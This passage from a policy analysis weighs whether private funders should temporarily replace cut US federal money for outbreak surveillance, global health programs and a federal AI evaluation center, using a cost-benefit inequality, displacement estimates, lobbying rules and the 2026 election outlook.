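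*Measuring the displacement and replacement of government health expenditure* (Dieleman and Hanlon, 2013) provides the best available clue, because it separates years when aid rose from years when it fell. A $1 increase in aid to governments displaced 62 cents of their own spending. A $1 decrease had no statistically significant effect, so the study found no evidence that governments restored their spending when aid fell, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out substantial replacement. *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed* (Murray, Dieleman and colleagues, 2013) had listed this as an open question while defending the original finding.

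If that pattern held in the US, it would be a serious problem for bridge grants, which depend on public money returning. But the federal government, unlike a finance ministry in a poor country, can borrow easily, and $5 million for a surveillance network makes no difference to its finances. Officials who ended such programs in 2025 were acting on a view of what government should do, so a statistical average of ordinary budget decisions cannot be used to predict how they would respond to a foundation's grant.

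### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The emergency funds did not exist when the administration made its first cuts, so they probably did not cause those cuts. Officials could have expected philanthropy to step in, but Bill Gates reportedly warned them not to expect that of his foundation. If the emergency funds displaced government money in 2025, they would therefore have done so mostly by making the government less likely to restore funding or by making later cuts easier.

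The administration's stated reasons for the cuts had little to do with philanthropy. It complained of waste, objected to particular vaccines and wanted other countries to pay more. Only the last of these concerns other people's money, and it could lead private gifts to increase federal funding rather than displace it. The administration wants other donors to give the Global Fund $2 for each US dollar. If private gifts counted toward that ratio, a $2 foundation gift could release $1 of federal money, up to any limit Congress had set, which would make r equal to −0.5.

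Gavi is the most useful test because it already had a very large private donor. Citing vaccine safety, Kennedy announced on June 26, 2025, that the US would not honor the Biden administration's promise of $1.6 billion over five years. The Gates Foundation stood by its own commitment of $1.6 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to Stambach's *US has slashed global vaccine funding*. A year later, the State Department agreed to release the $600 million that Congress had approved.

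The Gates Foundation's money did not stop officials from restoring theirs. But Stambach reports that Gavi's donors had left its five-year plan $3 billion short, so senators who wanted the money released could still point to children who would go without vaccines. Gavi is good evidence that existing private support does not by itself relieve a government of pressure to fund a program. We don't know what would have happened if the Gates Foundation had doubled its pledge.

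Congress also protected the CDC's global health budget, and officials reversed the mental health terminations within a day, without large-scale private replacement funding in either case. Visible harm may have brought the money back, but the outcomes fit equally well with the theory that Congress likes these programs and would have funded them regardless.

Displacement can explain very little of the biosecurity funding lost so far. The identifiable private rescues were so small that each dollar would have had to cause nearly $70 in government cuts (an r of nearly 70) to account for the $150 million drop in global health security funding.

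The household health surveys are a more plausible example of private money discouraging government funding. The Gates Foundation's grant did not cause the cut, because it came afterward. But until the grant ends in 2028, when advocates ask members of Congress to fund the surveys, any member can reply that the surveys already have a sponsor. The same reasoning may partly explain why the foundation has had trouble attracting other donors.

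Of the programs, a gift to the AI center would be the most likely to displace public money, because it would pass through the Commerce Department's accounts, where officials would certainly see it. If they would otherwise have covered the center's shortfall from money the department already controls, r would be 1. A gift to an outside testing group such as METR would carry less risk because it would not appear in the center's budget.

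A reasonable guess is that r is below 0.5 for short grants to nonprofits whose federal funding ended in 2025. It is likely higher for a gift to an agency that has money of its own, or for a foundation that takes over a well-known program for years. Nobody has measured r for any of these cases.

### When private money changes nothing, or helps

Some officials would cut a program whether or not anyone replaced its funding. HHS would have objected to mRNA flu vaccines just as much if a foundation had offered to pay for them. If the chance of restoration is close to zero either way, private money displaces almost no government funding, and r is close to zero.

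This argument is weaker than it looks, because the people who cut a program are often not the people who could restore it. Kennedy's opposition to Gavi, for example, did not stop the State Department from agreeing to release the money. Even a firm ideological cut may last only until the next election. A donor therefore has to consider how a gift will look to Congress or the next administration, as well as to the official who made the cut.

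Small grants are less likely to prompt further cuts. A $1.4 million grant to keep the fever network's laboratory open would be hard to notice in a global health security budget of $1.1 billion. Appropriators do not usually name projects that small, so they are unlikely to reduce the total because one of them has found a private funder. But the agency official who used to manage the grant would probably know, and might help decide which projects get money if funding returns. Donors who want others to join them also have to publicize the rescue, which alerts officials to the replacement money.

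The best reply is that a working program is easier to fund again than a closed one. An agency can send money within weeks to a laboratory that has trained staff, valid agreements and a bank account. If the laboratory has closed, the agency must first find someone willing to rebuild it, and an official who has to show results by the end of the year may prefer another project. PREDICT is consistent with this, because some of its staff were still working when USAID granted the emergency extension in 2020, so the agency had part of a team to extend.

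But PREDICT got its extension because a pandemic had started, and public money had kept those staff working. Its history shows that bridge funding can make a program easier to restore, but it is much weaker evidence about whether officials will want to restore one in a year without a major outbreak. In such a year, funders have to weigh keeping a program alive against letting people feel its loss. Closing the fever network would put pressure on officials only if people noticed, and a surveillance program that stops detecting outbreaks produces no immediate victims. Withholding private money as a pressure tactic therefore makes more sense for a clinic with many patients than for a laboratory that most voters have never heard of.

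### What funders can write into a grant

A public end date is the simplest safeguard. It limits how much the donor can lose to displacement and gives officials a deadline, which helps only if it falls at a useful point in the budget calendar. A funder who wants Congress to resume paying for the fever network should announce the date before the spring hearings and keep the money flowing for several months past October 1. Bridge funding that ended with fiscal 2025 would have run out four months before the president signed the 2026 global health law.

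An end date works only if officials believe it. If a foundation says it will leave in 2028 and then renews the grant, appropriators learn to wait for the next renewal. Leaving on schedule limits the foundation's spending, but Dieleman and Hanlon's estimates suggest that the government may not resume funding the laboratory.

Matching conditions deal with displacement more directly, because the donor pays only if the government pays too. The Global Fund and Gavi require governments to share the cost of their programs. In *Development partner influence on domestic health financing contributions in Senegal*, a donor described a minimum government share of 25 percent. Yet officials in Senegal disagreed about whether donor money still displaced government money. A ministry can also satisfy a condition on one program by taking money from another. Federspiel and Borghi also warn that budgets come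 under strain when many donors demand contributions to their favorite causes.

A matching offer to Washington is useful mainly when officials want the program and need help paying for it. An agency that has just ended the fever network would readily decline, and the funder would then have to either drop the condition or let the network close. A match might work better with the two host governments, which would gain a laboratory for part of its cost. It would also fit the administration's policy of moving countries toward paying for their own programs.

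Legal minimums on government spending can prevent cuts that a donor's conditions cannot. Early research on federal grants to American states suggested that the grants added to spending on their intended purpose instead of replacing the states' own money, which economists call the flypaper effect. *Does Government Funding Change Behavior?* attributes much of that finding to statistical problems and the remaining cases to rules that limit what the recipient government can do. A requirement that an agency maintain its own spending would be such a rule, and it would make the proposed foundation for NIST safer. But even a rule written by Congress is not a guarantee, since officials have left money unspent despite the binding minimums in the 2026 global health law.

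The form of support also matters. Sweeney, Suhrcke and Jeon (2018), in *The impact of SWAps on health aid displacement of domestic health expenditure*, studied arrangements in which donors and a government work from one plan for the whole health sector. They found that these arrangements may have reduced displacement, though they had expected the government's greater freedom to make it worse. Paying nonprofits directly also seems to reduce displacement, but Federspiel and Borghi caution that it can duplicate work and undermine a country's own plans. This is less of a worry for a canceled US project, because the nonprofit was usually doing the work already.

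Guarantees like GiveWell's need particular care. An official who knows that a charity will cover any missed payment can save the full amount by missing it, so r for a widely known guarantee could be as high as 1. A funder can reduce this risk by telling only the grantee, though that makes the funder less open.

Finally, a funder can state what it is not replacing. If a foundation saves only the fever network's laboratory, it should also announce that 40 clinics have stopped taking blood samples and that the laboratory can't detect outbreaks without those samples. Project Resource Optimization could truthfully report that donors had funded every project on its first list, but a busy congressional aide might take that to mean the problem was solved. Stating what remains unfunded costs nothing and gives advocates a specific loss to bring to Congress, though it won't persuade an official who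 is pleased with the cuts.

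## How can a funder decide about a single program?

A funder considering a bridge grant can put most of the relevant arguments into one inequality. If the grant costs G, it is worth making when

L + qR − D > kG

L is the value of the losses that the grant avoids while it lasts, such as outbreaks that would otherwise spread unnoticed. R is the cost of rebuilding the program after a lapse, and q is the chance that public money returns before the grant ends. The funder multiplies R by q because nobody will rebuild the program if the money never comes back. D is the public money that the grant is likely to displace. Finally, k is the value per dollar of the best other grant the funder could make, so kG is the value the funder gives up.

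### An example with numbers

The hypothetical fever network costs $5 million a year, so a two-year bridge grant would cost $10 million. Suppose the network would prevent $6 million of losses in those two years, rebuilding it would cost $20 million, and the grant would displace $2 million of public money. The funder's best alternative produces $1.20 of benefit per dollar, so the bridge grant has to produce more than $12 million in benefits.

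If public money has a 50 percent chance of returning, the benefit is 6 + (0.5 × 20) − 2 = $14 million, and the funder should pay. At 30 percent, the benefit is only $10 million, and the funder should decline. The break-even chance is 40 percent, but it is very sensitive to the other numbers.

| Change to the example | Break-even chance that public money returns |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| The grant avoids $9 million of losses, not $6 million | 25% |
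| The grant displaces $5 million, not $2 million | 55% |
| Rebuilding costs $10 million, not $20 million | 80% |
| The best alternative produces $2 per dollar, not $1.20 | 80% |

A program that is cheap to restart is therefore a poor candidate for a bridge grant, even if its federal funding is quite likely to return. But if the fever network avoided more than $14 million of losses, the grant would be worth making even with no chance of federal money returning, and the funder would not need to think of it as a bridge.

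Paying in stages can make a doubtful grant worthwhile. Suppose the funder commits $5 million for one year, expects to know by the end of it whether public money is coming, and pays for a second year only if it is. If the chance of that is 30 percent, the expected cost falls to $6.5 million, so the grant has to produce $7.8 million in benefits. The expected losses avoided fall to $3.9 million, but the expected saving on rebuilding is still $6 million. Even if displacement stays at $2 million, subtracting it leaves $7.9 million, just above the required amount.

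### Which numbers are guesses

The cost of the grant is the only number the funder knows in advance. The grantee can estimate much of the cost of rebuilding, such as hiring and equipment, but can't put a dollar figure on a health ministry's lost trust. GiveWell can estimate the value of its best alternative fairly reliably because it compares many health programs on the same terms. A funder choosing between a fever network and research on ultraviolet disinfection can make only a much less reliable estimate.

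The chance that public money returns and the amount displaced are both guesses about how officials will behave. The $2 million of displacement in the example assumes an r of 0.2. Writing the guesses down still helps, because two people who disagree about a grant may find that they disagree about only one number.

The most serious omission is rare catastrophes. Covid caused about 28 million excess deaths and trillions of dollars in economic losses, according to *Financing pandemic prevention, preparedness and response* (2025), a brief from The Independent Panel, an international group that reviewed the handling of the pandemic. If the next pandemic would cost $5 trillion, lowering its probability by one in a million would add $5 million to the fever network's benefit. A reduction of one in 100,000 would add $50 million, enough to justify funding it, and one in ten million would add only $500,000,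 but nobody can estimate the reduction precisely enough to distinguish between these cases.

A funder can still calculate a break-even point. With a 30 percent chance of restoration, the two-year grant falls $2 million short, so the network would have to lower the probability of a $5 trillion pandemic by one in 2.5 million to make up the difference. The funder then only has to judge whether the actual reduction would be larger or smaller. It should also count the alternative grant's effect on pandemic risk, because work on engineered pathogens might reduce the risk by more.

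The inequality also leaves out the effect of a rescue on officials choosing the next cut. It overstates the benefit if the grantee would have survived anyway on reserves or other donations.

### Does it matter who used to pay?

On one view, a funder should ignore who used to pay for a program and support whatever does the most good per dollar now. If two clinics serve equally sick patients, the fact that one lost a USAID grant is no reason to favor it. GiveWell came close to this position when it made canceled programs compete with everything else it could fund.

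The best argument for this view is that large gaps existed before 2025. The Independent Panel cites estimates, made before the cuts, that poorer countries and international bodies needed another $10 billion to $15 billion a year to prepare for pandemics. A funder who looks only at canceled programs will miss work that no government ever paid for. USAID also chose its projects partly for diplomatic reasons, so its old list is unlikely to be the best one for a private donor.

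This view sets the right standard, but a program's funding history is still useful. A canceled program may have a trained team and working equipment, which makes the next dollar go further. The government may restore its funding, or a gift may keep it from doing so. The inequality accounts for all of this without favoring the program for having once been federal. The Independent Panel similarly based its priorities on danger rather than on who had paid before. It urged philanthropists to fill gaps in the most vulnerable and highest-risk places, and funders generally to keep surveillance systems running.

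Funders who rank programs by good per dollar tend to favor whatever they can measure, which has already put outbreak surveillance at a disadvantage. Some canceled programs had also made promises to people, such as patients halfway through a drug trial. A funder who thinks somebody ought to keep those promises might reasonably accept somewhat less good per dollar.

### When advocacy is worth more than replacement

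A funder can judge a campaign to restore federal funding in the same terms as a bridge grant. The expected gain is the appropriation at stake, multiplied by how much the campaign raises the chance that Congress provides it, multiplied by the share that officials then spend on the work.

Global health security received about $150 million less in 2026 than in 2024. If a $1 million campaign raised the chance that Congress restores that money for a year by one percentage point, and each public dollar produced a dollar of benefit, the campaign's expected gain would be $1.5 million, or $1.50 per dollar spent. That is slightly better than the two-year grant to the fever network, which produced $1.40 per dollar even with a 50% chance of restoration.

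The advantage of campaigning grows with the size of the appropriation. Raising the odds of Gavi's $600 million by one percentage point would be worth $6 million. The AI center's appropriation and the administration's 2027 request differ by only $17 million, so one point there would be worth $170,000. A $1 million campaign for the center would have to raise the odds by about seven points to match the funder's best alternative.

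This reasoning depends almost entirely on the assumption that $1 million moves the odds by a percentage point, which nobody can check even afterwards, because Congress decides only once. Large appropriations also attract many other advocates, so another $1 million may move the odds by much less. And when appropriators divide a fixed total, as they often do, more money for global health security may mean less for another program that also saves lives.

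This reasoning fails when officials withhold the money. If they spent only 70 percent of the restored $150 million, the campaign's expected gain would fall to $1.05 million, less than the $1.2 million the funder could achieve elsewhere. If they spent none of it, even a successful campaign in Congress would gain nothing. A funder facing that problem should direct the campaign at the agency or the courts instead.

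### What tax law allows

US tax law makes it hard for a private foundation to campaign for an appropriation. Alliance for Justice's *The Self-Defense Exception to Lobbying* describes the tax on foundations' lobbying as prohibitive. The tax covers direct lobbying (communicating with legislators or their staff to influence legislation) and grassroots lobbying (trying to sway public opinion about legislation). A spending bill is legislation, so a foundation can't pay for advertisements urging voters to support $100 million for the AI center.

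A foundation could still pay for an estimate of what the center needs and give it to Congress, because the IRS lists an exception for nonpartisan analysis, study and research. Treasury rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) also allow a foundation to give general support to a charity that lobbies, as long as the foundation does not earmark the grant for lobbying.

The tax applies to attempts to influence legislation, including lobbying over the size of an appropriation. A foundation can generally urge the State Department to spend money that Congress has already provided, or support a lawsuit to compel the spending, without incurring the tax.

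Public charities, which raise their money from many donors, may lobby within limits. Most can choose a limit that rises with their annual spending. For charities that spend more than $1.5 million, the limit is $225,000 plus 5 percent of spending above $1.5 million, up to a maximum of $1 million, according to Robinson Bradshaw's *Understanding the Limits on Lobbying by Grantmakers*. A charity that spends $5 million a year could spend up to $400,000 of it on lobbying, including at most $100,000 on grassroots lobbying. A charity that exceeds its limit owes a 25 percent tax on the excess, under the U.S. Code's *Tax on excess expenditures to influence legislation*.

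Charities that don't choose the scale must keep lobbying from becoming a "substantial part" of their work, a term neither the IRS nor the courts have defined precisely. Caplin & Drysdale's *Private Foundation Grants to Public Charities Engaged in Advocacy on Environmental Issues* mentions an organization that lost its tax exemption in the 1960s after spending only 2 percent of its budget on lobbying. A charity planning a serious lobbying campaign would usually be safer with the scale.

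Community foundations are public charities, so they can make grants specifically for lobbying. A wealthy donor can also pay for lobbying personally. Funders of the fever network might therefore divide the costs, with a private foundation paying the scientists and an individual donor paying for the lobbying in Congress.

### The campaigns for the AI center

Advocates have campaigned for the AI center's budget every year since it was founded. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) reported that in April 2024 more than 80 companies, universities and nonprofits, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, asked Congress to meet NIST's request for $48 million for AI work. Congress instead carried over the previous year's funding, leaving the center with up to $10 million.

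In May 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) and 23 other signers, including Anthropic, sent Senate appropriators a similar letter. They asked for an additional $47.7 million for NIST's research account. The following January, Congress increased NIST's total budget from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion. In *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, the group's announcement of the increase, MacKenzie pointed out that the group had led the letter.

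The letter may have helped, but the increase is poor evidence that it did. Much of the new money seems to have been for local projects that individual members of Congress requested. Federal Budget IQ notes that the 2026 bill contained such projects, including in NIST's research account, while the 2025 law had none. NIST's own laboratory programs shrank, and the center's limit did not rise.

Congress did reject the administration's proposal to cut NIST's research and standards work by $150 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. But Congress also rejected many other science cuts that year, so it might have protected NIST without any letter about AI.

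In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other signers asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and the center, without naming an amount. A House subcommittee approved its bill nine days later, so the letter had little time to influence it. According to House Appropriations Committee Democrats, the bill provided $725 million for NIST's research programs, excluding local projects. That is about $119 million less than NIST's laboratories received in 2026.

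If Congress provides the $27 million that the administration requested for the center that spring, it could be because of the advocates, the White House or the jump in AI's hacking abilities. A funder that gave $500,000 to one of the advocacy groups would therefore have no good way to tell how much difference its money made.

Some advocates want changes that money won't buy. On June 30, 2026, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked two White House officials to let the center resume publishing its evaluations, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The request had not succeeded by November, but a campaign for publication would cost far less than replacing the center's tests.

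### The campaign to release global health money

Efforts to free withheld global health money look more successful. Unlock Aid sought $180,000 for a campaign in 2025. A year later, officials promised Gavi its money, and they apparently committed more than $1 billion in other funds soon after members of Congress demanded it.

Dividing $1 billion by $180,000 would be a mistake, because officials had already planned how to use most of the money, and agencies often sign many awards in September as the fiscal year ends. The pressure also did not free the money held back for closing USAID. The Gavi decision is better evidence that pressure works, because officials had openly opposed the payment. But that pressure seems to have come from senators with power over the State Department's budget, and donors cannot buy that kind of influence.

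### What the November 2026 elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The elections probably improved the odds of restoration only modestly, because Republican appropriators had already rejected many of the president's cuts. For example, the president wanted to cut the National Science Foundation, which is funded by the same bill as NIST, by nearly 55 percent, while House Republicans proposed 20 percent, according to *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social science organizations. The Republican-led Senate committee later proposed a modest increase (McKenzie, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, 2026).

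The president can still veto a spending bill, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him. The 2026 package that funded NIST passed with well over two-thirds in both, 397–28 in the House and 82–15 in the Senate, according to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. A small biosecurity program is fairly safe in a bill like that, because the president would have to veto the whole bill to stop it. It would be less safe in a bill that only Democrats supported.

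Biosecurity also competes with other issues for the new majority's attention. *Lame-Duck Congress Faces a Shutdown Deadline* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has named Medicaid, the Iran war, tariffs and health insurance tax credits as priorities. Democrats might give up a few million dollars in surveillance funding to win on one of those issues.

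Any new money will take time. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican appropriator, expected another stopgap lasting until February or March after the current one expires on December 11. The administration reportedly suggested March 31. A grantee might therefore wait until summer for an award from a full-year bill, so a bridge grant that ended with the stopgap would end too early.

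The administration's control over spending is the bigger obstacle. Even NIST's 2026 spending plan was still under executive branch review in June, almost five months after the president signed the bill, according to a budget presentation by NIST (2026).

Democrats proposed strong limits on withholding funds for 2026 but could not get enough Republican votes, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Must Enact Strong Guardrails for 2027 in Spending Bills* (2026). Congress passed weaker protections, and the administration often ignored those that were nonbinding or had no enforcement mechanism. The center, a progressive think tank, wants clear limits in the law itself, which would also help anyone who sued over withheld money. Democrats will soon have more power to write such limits, but the president can veto them, and a laboratory may not be able to wait for a lawsuit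 to end.

Before the elections, a reasonable guess was a 75 percent chance that Congress would keep funding foreign outbreak work. If it did, there was perhaps a 45 percent chance that the administration would pay for a given project or a close successor within two years, which made the combined chance about 34 percent. After the elections, 85 percent and 50 percent seem reasonable, for a combined chance of about 43 percent. That would be just enough to justify the two-year grant to the fever network, though a small error in either guess would reverse the answer.

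| What might return within two years | Chance before the elections | Chance after | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal money for a foreign outbreak project | 34% | 43% | The administration chooses which projects to fund |
| More than $10 million a year for the AI center | 50% | 65% | Congress has to pass a full-year bill |
| Regular publication by the AI center | 15% | 20% | The administration controls publication |
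| The canceled mRNA flu vaccine contracts | 5% | 5% | HHS opposes the technology |

These are rough judgments, and a funder with good contacts in Congress or the agencies should replace them with its own. For programs that current officials oppose outright, the next presidential term may matter more than the new Congress. A two-year grant starting in January 2027 would end just before the next president takes office in January 2029. Even a sympathetic administration would need several months to start making awards, so a funder waiting for that administration should budget for nearly three years.

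### The risk of retaliation

Fear of retaliation made some foundations hesitate in 2025, and a funder can include that risk in its decision. Suppose a foundation gives away $100 million a year, and one grant adds a 1 percent chance that an investigation will stop its giving for a year. The expected cost is $1 million. In the fever network example with an even chance of restoration, the grant beats the alternative by $2 million, so it would still be worth making. If the chance of an investigation stopping the foundation's giving rose by 3 percent instead, the expected cost would be $3 million and the grant would not be worth making.

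Nobody has good figures for the probability that officials will retaliate against a funder, but it surely varies with the grant. Paying nurses to test blood is unlikely to anger many officials. A lawsuit against OMB or a public campaign against a cabinet secretary is riskier, and an advocacy budget doesn't reflect that risk. Funders of AI safety may be more exposed than most, because the administration has already attacked the movement many of them are associated with. Officials might also punish the grantee by ending its other federal contracts, so a funder should ask the grantee before publicizing a grant that replaces federal money.

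Congress can threaten foundations too. A 2024 bill, H.R. 9495, would have let the Treasury remove the tax exemption of nonprofits it accused of supporting terrorism. A foundation may lobby legislators directly against a bill that threatens its tax-exempt status, according to RSM's *Protecting private foundations amid the uncertainty of new tax laws*. But the Council on Foundations' *Self-Defense Communications Exception for Private Foundations* explains that this exception does not cover urging the public to oppose the bill.

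A hostile bill is less likely to pass now that Democrats are taking over Congress. The elections did less to reduce the risk of an investigation, because the president still controls the Justice Department and the IRS. Several foundations could share a controversial grant, so that officials would have to act against all of them to stop it. A foundation acting alone could still pay for the fever network's laboratory and leave the lawsuit to a funder with less to lose.
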